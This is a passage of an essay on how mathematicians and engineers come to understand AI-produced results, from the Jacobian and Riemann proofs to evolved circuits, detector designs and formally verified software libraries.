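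Erdős's arrangement is a rescaled square grid. Eight grid points lie at a distance of √5 from any given one, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the signs and order can vary. Sixteen lie at a distance of √65, and 32 at a distance of √1105. The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the count. If a large grid shrinks by a factor of √1105, most of its points have 32 others exactly one unit away. Using more primes gives more pairs but lengthens the distance, which has to stay smaller than the grid. The number of pairs per point therefore grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

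The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi. OpenAI's model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. According to the number theorist Arul Shankar, Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. In a larger system, one ordinary prime can split into more factors, and the supply of numbers with length exactly 1 grows exponentially with the size of the system. Two other quantities also grow and work against this, but number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of number fields that keep them under control. The last step projects a high-dimensional pattern of points onto a plane.

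OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it. Daniel Litt, one of them, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. Alon, Bloom and colleagues then gave their own version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, with a central argument of about five pages. Victor Wang, one of the paper's nine authors, says it requires one or two semesters of graduate number theory. He adds that a somewhat longer argument might have been harder to check, because people would have been less willing to spend time on it. Explaining the proof took weeks at most. Thomas Bloom had put the problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems on 16 April, and was commenting on its solution about a month later.

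The group changed the argument as they rewrote it. The model had used many primes and carefully balanced their number against the drawbacks of the larger number systems. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough, and the short version uses 101. The group also found that one step resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose, and that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built number fields of the required kind. The model's paper did not properly credit this earlier work, a concern that Melanie Matchett Wood raises. At least one of the model's choices remains a puzzle. It built its number fields in steps of three, though steps of two would have been simpler, and its written reasoning contains only a passing remark that steps of two might bring "nuisances".

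The group understood the result well, if understanding means being able to extend a result, explain it and predict where it fails. The model's proof gives no value for δ. The short version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With 10¹⁰⁰ points, ignoring constant factors, δ = 0.014 gives about 25 pairs per point, while the earlier value gives barely more than one. Somebody who knew only that the proof was correct would not know which steps to tighten to get a larger δ.

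Sawin could also explain where the idea stops working. The most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Sawin worked out that this gives Erdős's original bound whichever system one picks, so people who tried it would have seen no sign that the choice mattered. Sawin also found serious obstacles to using the method on two related questions: the smallest number of distinct distances that n points can determine, and the number of unit distances in three-dimensional space. For distinct distances, each prime contributes a factor only slightly larger than 1, which is too little to offset the loss from using a larger number system.

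The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about how much they had learned. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when considering whether people now understand discrete geometry better. The construction suggests that number theory matters more to such problems than people had suspected, but it provides no new geometric tools. Wood believes that the same kinds of experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had asked them to look for one a month earlier and they had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's solution. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to build a counterexample and failed, warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

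Timothy Gowers proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the full set would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances. This may help explain why mathematicians digested the proof so quickly, since an expert who needs few hints to find a proof probably needs little help to follow it. Gowers also admitted that he lacked the number theory to assess the disproof in detail. The group understood the proof collectively, but some members understood much more of it than others.

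### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question behind the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point (x, y, z) to another point, where the coordinates can be complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible in a small neighbourhood of every point. According to the conjecture, it must then be reversible everywhere, so no two points end up in the same place.

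On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, took its title from his casual message. The map has three components:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated 20 July, confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle, and checks in Lean appeared the same day.

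The formula is easy to verify, but nobody could tell from it how it was found. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) repeats Terence Tao's count that a general map of this degree has 360 coefficients to choose, while 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero for the determinant to be constant. A blind search would have had almost no chance of finding the formula.

Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, two days after the announcement. Others had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao tried to retell with little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as possible. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

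Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et² to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three could be L, with the other two making up Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, a very slight change to the cubic moves its three roots only a little, and it is still clear which of them belonged to L. For such pairs, multiplication is therefore locally invertible but not one-to-one, and a counterexample needs both properties.

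There are two complications. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by setting a quantity called the resultant to 1, which also guarantees that L and Q share no root. The pairs must also form an ordinary three-dimensional space, since the conjecture is about maps on such spaces. L and Q have five coefficients between them. Fixing the resultant removes one degree of freedom, and Tao removes another by allowing only cubics whose s²t coefficient is 1. This leaves two equations:

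a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

For any value of a except zero, b and c can be anything, and they determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, while d and e can be anything. So each value of a gives one plane of solutions, and Tao shows that the planes fit together into ordinary three-dimensional space. There are three essentially different ways to restrict the cubics, and only one has this property. Tao writes that he does not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

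After this, the three points in Alpöge's example no longer look arbitrary. In Tao's coordinates, the point they all map to corresponds to the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and each of the three points takes a different factor as L. The formula alone showed that the three points collide. The digestion also explained why there are three, gave a reason why the map is nevertheless reversible close up, and ruled out some similar constructions.

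Other mathematicians had also started to build on the example. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, A. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and on 23 July David Speyer explained them geometrically, using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao generalised this explanation to every dimension above two and found maps that typically send arbitrarily many points to the same point. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

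Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how somebody could have found the example without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from a remark by a former student, Stefan Maubach. The third component of Alpöge's map is a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and a reversible map cannot have a component that factors in this way. Van den Essen therefore took the simplest suitable product, x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z), and looked for two more polynomials that would make the determinant constant. He made the simplest choice at every step and solved for the remaining numbers. The result is Alpöge's map with each coordinate rescaled.

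The derivation uses only elementary algebra, so by September a specialist could rebuild the example from scratch. But van den Essen already knew that an answer existed and roughly what one component looked like. He admits that at first glance he thought it too much to hope that a polynomial of this kind could work in three dimensions. Rebuilding the example with that knowledge is a smaller achievement than finding it unaided, but a much larger one than checking it.

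The rush of later papers is harder to interpret. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a report that tens of them appeared within a week, many written with AI help. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with assisting in the proofs and the writing, but says the main idea was his own. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) relied far more on AI. The Gaussian moments conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false as well. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro produced a counterexample in four variables without human intervention after the first prompt, and Claude Fable 5 then found one in three variables. Since AI systems can now extend one another's results, a new theorem is good evidence of human understanding only if its author can also explain what idea led to it, as Sawin and van den Essen both did.

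### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company put the average effort at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer setting. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's model had also disproved the unit distance conjecture without human steering, so people can still come to understand a proof that had no human collaborator. The October release differed more in the number of results that arrived together.

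*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems in the release as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model had succeeded on roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which left more than 200 that people still had to check by reading. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, a repair rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

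Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 372 results have been explained. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. Specialists quickly discussed a few of the most famous, and the number theorist Frank Calegari published a short digest of some of the results on 8 October. But giving every result a team the size of the one that worked on the unit distance proof would mean filling more than 3,300 places. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* repeats the observation that every AI-generated proof "begins life as an unsolved exposition problem", which would mean that OpenAI created 372 such problems in a day while solving up to 372 others.

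The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how far the number of primes up to x strays from a smooth estimate. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the edges of the strip, which narrow as the imaginary part grows. In 199 pages, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part greater than 7/8 or, by symmetry, less than 1/8. The error in estimating the number of primes up to x is therefore at most about x^(7/8).

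Leech and colleagues found little reason to doubt this result, because the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function. They say its main contribution is a way to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. Within days, other mathematicians could check the proof, place it among known methods and cite it. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem after 45 days. Experts who had spent those weeks on the 199 pages may still have learned a useful method, but anyone who wanted only the theorem no longer needed to read them.

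The model also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This version of David Hilbert's tenth problem had been open since 1970, when mathematicians settled the version for whole-number solutions. The 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed by 10 October. A reader has to follow all three new proofs to understand the result, and an error in either of the other two would invalidate this one.

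*'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes mathematicians as split between excitement and alarm over the release. One told the newspaper that a person who had done the same work would instantly receive a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. OpenAI promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results and to explain results better in later papers.

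### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with the generalised version for a larger family of functions. The hypothesis implies that the error in estimating the number of primes up to x is at most about √x. For primes up to 10¹⁶, that is about 10⁸, compared with 10¹⁴ under the October theorem, ignoring smaller factors.

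Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. He said that an ordinary-language version would have been huge and unreadable, and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, so even he could explain only some of it. He set the early direction of the search, starting from a toy version of the problem, and says that a decisive idea late in the argument came from Claude.

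Checking went much faster. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes a separate check done with the help of an AI coding tool. It sets out the five main theorems exactly as written in Lean and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. The check included a scan of the files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. By 21 November Rubinstein's computers had compiled every file and replayed them all through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted the 1,484,729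 definitions and statements on which the theorems depend. Andrew Sutherland at MIT also checked the proof, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anybody could repeat the work.

So within a day people had overwhelming evidence that the theorem is true, and almost no idea why. Two kinds of work have since tried to make the proof easier to handle, and their results have moved in opposite directions:

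| Date | Text | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean proof | about 17 million lines |
| 21 November | Rubinstein's guide, first version | 164 pages |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages |
| 25 November | Rewritten Lean proof, compact edition | about 76,000 lines |
| 25 November | Rewritten Lean proof, readable edition | about 300,000 lines |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the rewritten proof with Claude. The compact edition proves the same five theorems in less than a two-hundredth of the space, and six different kernels accepted it. Removing so much unnecessary material makes the proof considerably easier to check or study. But the compact edition is written to pass a kernel, which checks every step and doesn't require an explanation of why the steps come in that order. The edition meant for human readers is four times as long.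 Similarly, the longer of the two proofs about sums of two squares, which uses Gaussian integers, is the one that shows why the result holds. The Jacobian counterexample fits into a social media post, but Tao needed several pages to explain it.

In his guide, Rubinstein tries to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory, for the Riemann zeta function only. He wrote it with three AI systems as an aid to studying the proof. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It does not prove the main inequality but reduces it to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. It names the inputs it takes from the Lean code and works through the simplest case in full. Rubinstein calls it a work in progress and lists what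 he still has to write up.

These gaps show how far people's understanding had got two days after the announcement. They don't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked the whole original argument. A reader of the guide can explain how the last part of the argument works, and can see thirteen places where the only explanation so far is that the computer checked it. Readers also have to make sure that the guide describes the proof correctly, because the kernel checked the code, not the commentary.

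Jack Thorne, a number theorist, lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. Plus Maths reported in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre to hear him. Mathematicians clearly want an explanation of the proof.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that a proof like this is not yet what mathematicians need. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word, since in principle any mathematician can check the argument for themselves. To do this, a proof has to be intelligible, and people have to be able to share its ideas and build on them. Mathematicians have long treated a complete formal proof as the ideal for ordinary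 proofs, but De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead them to choose a different ideal.

The opposing view is that correctness is the achievement. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation. All of them became unconditional on 20 November, including those proved by people who will never read the Lean code, and no one had to explain the proof first. For example, mathematicians could previously prove that one fast test for prime numbers is always right only by assuming the generalised hypothesis. Now they know it is always right.

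De Toffoli and Duede are also less clearly right about trust than about insight. Someone who accepts the theorem because Lean accepted it does not have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for it. Anyone with enough computing power can download the compact edition and rerun the check, which took Rubinstein's cluster five hours. For the check to be mistaken, six separately written kernels would all have to be wrong in the same way. But the check does not show anyone a reason for the result. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof that can be used as a step in other arguments, but not yet one that would help a mathematician find the next theorem. Keeping track of which kind of proof one has matters much more than deciding whether to reserve the word "proof" for the second kind.

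The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but announces no award. The institute wrote its rules before formal verification was so powerful, but says that the principles behind them still hold and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects the route from the announcement to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous and sees value in an unhurried evaluation.

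Under this policy, verification is necessary but not enough. The institute took a similar position in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, when it hoped that analysis of the claimed solution would bring new understanding. It agrees with De Toffoli and Duede about what mathematics is for, but one can hold its position and still accept that the theorem is proved.

### What four cases can show

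The Riemann proof looks worse than it should because it is newer. Mathematicians have had two weeks to study it, compared with more than six months for the unit distance proof. The Jacobian conjecture at the same point is a fairer comparison. Eleven days after the Jacobian announcement, mathematicians had an infinite family of counterexamples, a geometric explanation, Tao's digestion and Gao's generalisation. After two weeks with the Riemann proof, they had a much shorter text for the computer and a guide with thirteen gaps. They understood less of the Riemann proof at a similar stage, though months of work by number theorists could still change that.

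Four cases are too few to tell whether short proofs are easier to understand than long ones, because the proofs differed in other ways too. The two arguments that people digested quickly were short, but they also used ideas close to ones that specialists already had, and specialists took them up at once. Length may also affect attention directly, as Wang suspected, since people are more willing to start on five pages than on 199. Attention alone is not enough, because the Riemann proof received at least as much as the others and people still understand it least. But that proof is the longest of the proofs and, by Alpöge's account, draws on an unusual breadth of mathematics, and one case is not enough to tell which matters more.

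The two digested results are also both counterexamples, so the AI system produced an object that people could analyse. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many zeros, and its proof has no comparable object. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things without any deep new idea. Most AI-produced results in mathematics are not counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classified only 78 of the 372 October results, about 21 per cent, that way.

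These cases probably make the record look better than it is, because three of the four are single famous problems, which attract effort that ordinary problems do not. The October release is the closest thing to an ordinary sample, but we don't know how many of its results have been explained. A better test would be to draw perhaps thirty of those results at random, give suitable specialists a fixed number of hours with each, and record whether they could explain it, extend it and predict where its method fails. Until somebody runs such a test, the unit distance proof is evidence of what a strong group can do with a short AI proof that it wants to understand, and it would be a mistake to expect the same for the 372 October results or any other large body of AI-produced research.

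## Case reports from science and engineering, where things work without an explanation

A mathematician with a computer-checked proof knows that the theorem holds in every case, even if nobody can say why. Engineers and scientists usually know only that a device or drug worked in the cases they tried, and they have to judge whether it will work in the next one. An explanation helps them see which circumstances matter, and without one they depend on having tried enough of the right cases.

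### A circuit that fitted one corner of one chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex, in which a computer program evolved an electronic circuit without any information about how circuits work. The hardware was a reconfigurable chip, whose small logic cells change their functions and connections when someone loads a new string of bits. Thompson used 100 of its 4,096 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or extra components, but this circuit had neither, and each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves repeated.

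The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then made the next 50 from the better strings, recombining some and making a few random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

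Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered by fixing the outputs of cells at constant values and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no wired path by which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

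The program scored circuits only on their output voltage, measured on one small patch of silicon, so any property of the patch that raised the score was as useful as the wiring. Digital designers avoid this by using only the logical behaviour that every chip of a given type should share. Thompson's circuit instead used its logic gates as amplifiers, and because it had no clock, its timing depended only on physical properties such as resistance, capacitance and delay. Those properties vary between nominally identical chips and change with temperature. The 1,800 bits did not record which of them the circuit depended on. Loading the same bits onto a second chip would produce a physically different circuit.

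The program's roughly 250,000 evaluations all took place on the same 100 cells, so they gave no evidence about how a circuit would perform on any others. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he did move the final population of circuits to a different region of the same one. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, and the program needed another 100 generations to recover perfect performance. The loss was modest, but nobody could have worked out its size beforehand. The circuit also began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

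As a remedy, Thompson proposed having the program score each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would do badly. This did not require anyone to understand the circuit. Thompson expected it to help but warned that no experiment could cover every combination of conditions.

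### Wireless chips in unreadable shapes

The chips that handle high-frequency radio signals contain patterns of metal that act as antennas, filters and signal splitters. Karahan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* that designing these patterns can take years of expertise, and that engineers do it by adjusting templates they already know. Their team, led from Princeton University, trained a neural network to predict how an arbitrary metal shape would respond to radio waves. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the shapes and kept those with the best predicted response. The team manufactured a handful of the designs, and they worked.

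The shapes look random. The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (quoted in The Engineer). Princeton University (2025) also describes layouts that "defy intuition" but outperform conventional ones.

As with Thompson's circuit, nobody can point to a part of these chips and say what it is for. But engineers can use well-tested equations to calculate how a metal shape will respond from its geometry and materials, so they can simulate a finished design without relying on the neural network that proposed it. The drawing specifies nearly everything that affects the chip's behaviour, whereas much of what Thompson's circuit depended on was in the silicon and not in the design. A factory can therefore make a second copy with some confidence. Researchers at the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering use a similar method for 3D-printed microwave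 parts, and the college reports that the devices keep performing well when manufacturing varies slightly.

A missing explanation matters little while a device works, but it matters more when somebody wants to repair or adapt the design, because no one knows which features can safely change. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by running the search again with a new target. The FAMU-FSU researchers expect their method to extend to larger devices without starting over. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (USC Viterbi, 2026) describes a newer approach that arranges metal in several layers of a chip, where the Princeton work used one. Both extensions rely on the search tool. Engineers can get further designs for as long as they have the tool, but they may not learn much from each design that would help them without it.

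### Gravitational-wave detectors that physicists took apart

Physicists who use algorithms to design detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that colliding black holes send out, put much more effort into explaining the results. The existing LIGO detectors split a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long and measure tiny differences in the light that returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better layouts of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. Because there are far too many layouts to try one by one, they built a general template with up to several hundred adjustable settings that determine the layout. An algorithm called Urania then adjusted these settings to improve the detector's sensitivity in a simulator.

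After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search had found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector. Krenn and colleagues first tuned Voyager's own settings for each purpose, so the gains had to come from new layouts. One design, for studying the aftermath of neutron star collisions, was about 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which would let it detect events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large. These figures come from simulation, and nobody had built any of the detectors.

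The physicists then simplified several of the best designs by removing every component whose removal made little difference, and worked out how the rest functioned. They gave detailed accounts of three:

- **A general-purpose detector** feeds each arm with its own 36-watt laser, where Voyager uses a single 152-watt one. It reduces noise by a technique close to one that physicists had already proposed.
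- **A supernova detector** places a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors inside a ring of light. The pressure of light on the mirrors amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly.
- **A detector for neutron star collisions** uses a similar light cavity but feeds in laser light at an unusual place. Krenn and colleagues call it the least intuitive of the three, and they gave up half of its sensitivity to make it simpler.

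The explanation of the supernova design also passed a test. If light pressure on the mirrors caused the amplification, mirrors too heavy for light to move should not produce it. The physicists set the mirror masses to infinity in the simulator, and the amplification vanished. They recognised the mechanism as a new generalisation of a known effect, the optical spring, and other people can now try it in other detectors. An engineer with only the winning settings could build that one detector but would not know what to reuse in others. Krenn and colleagues published the layouts of the dozens of remaining designs so that others could look for tricks in them.

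Urania also exploited weaknesses in its test, much as Thompson's program had exploited one chip. The simulator measured sensitivity at separate frequencies across the target range. With fewer than 100 frequencies, the search produced detectors with very narrow peaks exactly at the measured frequencies, which would be nearly useless between them. After simplifying their designs, the physicists also found that the ones with very short cavities would have unacceptable noise from heat in the mirror coatings, which their main calculation had left out. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again, which reduced the problem.

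People who understood detectors in general could spot the two mistakes, even if they did not yet understand this design. They knew that gravitational waves do not arrive only at selected frequencies and that warm mirrors jitter. A team with the same algorithm but less knowledge of physics might have built a detector that excelled only in simulation.

### Protein shapes and new antibiotics

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000 laboratory-measured shapes to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In a 2020 contest, the organisers withheld newly measured structures until entrants had submitted their answers, and many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold also estimates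 how reliable each part of a prediction is, which helps biologists judge where to be careful.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the chain folds into it. A biologist who wants to know where a drug might attach to the protein can often start from the predicted shape and check it in the laboratory. The prediction is much less help in explaining why a particular mutation makes the protein fold wrongly, because that requires understanding the folding process.

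Antibiotic researchers have tried to get some of the explanation from the model itself. In 2023 a team led by James Collins at MIT reported training neural networks on about 39,000 compounds that it had tested against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection. The networks then scored some 12 million other compounds. For promising compounds, the team used the model to identify the fragment of the molecule that was enough on its own to produce a high score. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found a new family that also reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

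Chemists can use the fragment to predict which part of a molecule to keep while they change the rest, and that other molecules containing it should work too. Experiments can test both predictions. But the fragment explains the model's score, not how the drug kills bacteria. The team needed separate experiments for that, and the results suggested that the compounds disrupt an electrical and chemical gradient that bacteria need to survive.

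### An answer that came with its own explanation

In some cases the explanation is the result itself. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic, relies on mathematical curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that each curve comes from a "seed" number, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where it got them. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and people had spent years trying to guess the sentence.

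An internal version of Claude found the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee who posed the problem did not mention the joke-sentence theory, which may have helped. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the generator's 1,842nd number.

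Anyone who can program can repeat this. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, did so before announcing the result. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the starting times and links to the program. About four billion starting times with 10,000 tries each give about 4 × 10¹³ candidates, out of about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The odds of hitting a particular seed by luck are therefore less than one in 10³⁴, which rules out coincidence.

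The explanation also answers whether the NSA could have planted a weakness in the curves, which nobody could have settled by testing them. Cryptographers had attacked the curves for more than 25 years without finding a weakness, and most already trusted them, but failed attacks cannot exclude a weakness that only the NSA knew how to find. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to plant one that required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. If the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 63 million), and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had about a billion choices (2³⁰), a trillion times too few.

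Valsorda still cannot explain why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that seem to qualify. This gap does little harm, because the allowance of 16 curves per second is there to cover it. People know what is unexplained and how much difference it could make.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Six days later, Anthropic announced results of the opposite kind, in which people have a guarantee but almost no prospect of reading the proof behind it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests cover only the inputs they try, so Claude instead proved that no input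 up to 64 megabytes can crash the tested code.

At one line a second, a person would need almost six years without sleep to read the proofs in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The Rocq proof assistant checks the proofs.

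Users can rely on the result without following those lines, but they need to understand what the proofs establish, which can be explained in a few sentences. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries' code. They show that, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system, the programs will exit normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks. They do not cover other entry points, larger inputs, or faults in the real hardware. They also do not show that the programs give the right answers, so a library that always returned the wrong result without crashing would satisfy them.

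An overseer therefore knows exactly where the guarantee stops, which nobody could say about Thompson's circuit. People also learned from the attempt, since Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzz testing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a region of memory. A programmer can understand and learn from such a bug without reading the proof. But if the programmer later changes the library, the old proof no longer applies, and writing a new one by hand would be impractical. Maintainers who want to keep the guarantee will probably need an AI system each time.

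### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine has long used unexplained treatments, which could be a reason not to worry about AI-produced results. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. But Carter points out that metformin came from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials. AI systems might supply discoveries without that history.

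Such drugs are reassuring largely because of how doctors use them. Under general anaesthesia, a specialist monitors the patient's breathing and heartbeat throughout and adjusts the dose within minutes. Lithium, which steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, is toxic at doses not far above the useful one, so doctors measure its level in the blood. In both cases, doctors knew the signs of danger and could respond to them. But without knowing how lithium works, chemists had less to go on in designing a better version, and doctors still struggle to predict which patients it will help.

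Carter goes further and argues that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. Metformin and the Princeton chips count against this if "interpret" means "explain". The claim is more convincing if it means that people must know what to make, how to use it and what would count as failure. An AI system could supply all of that for a new drug without anyone knowing why the drug works, and trials would then test it as they did metformin.

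### When testing can stand in for understanding

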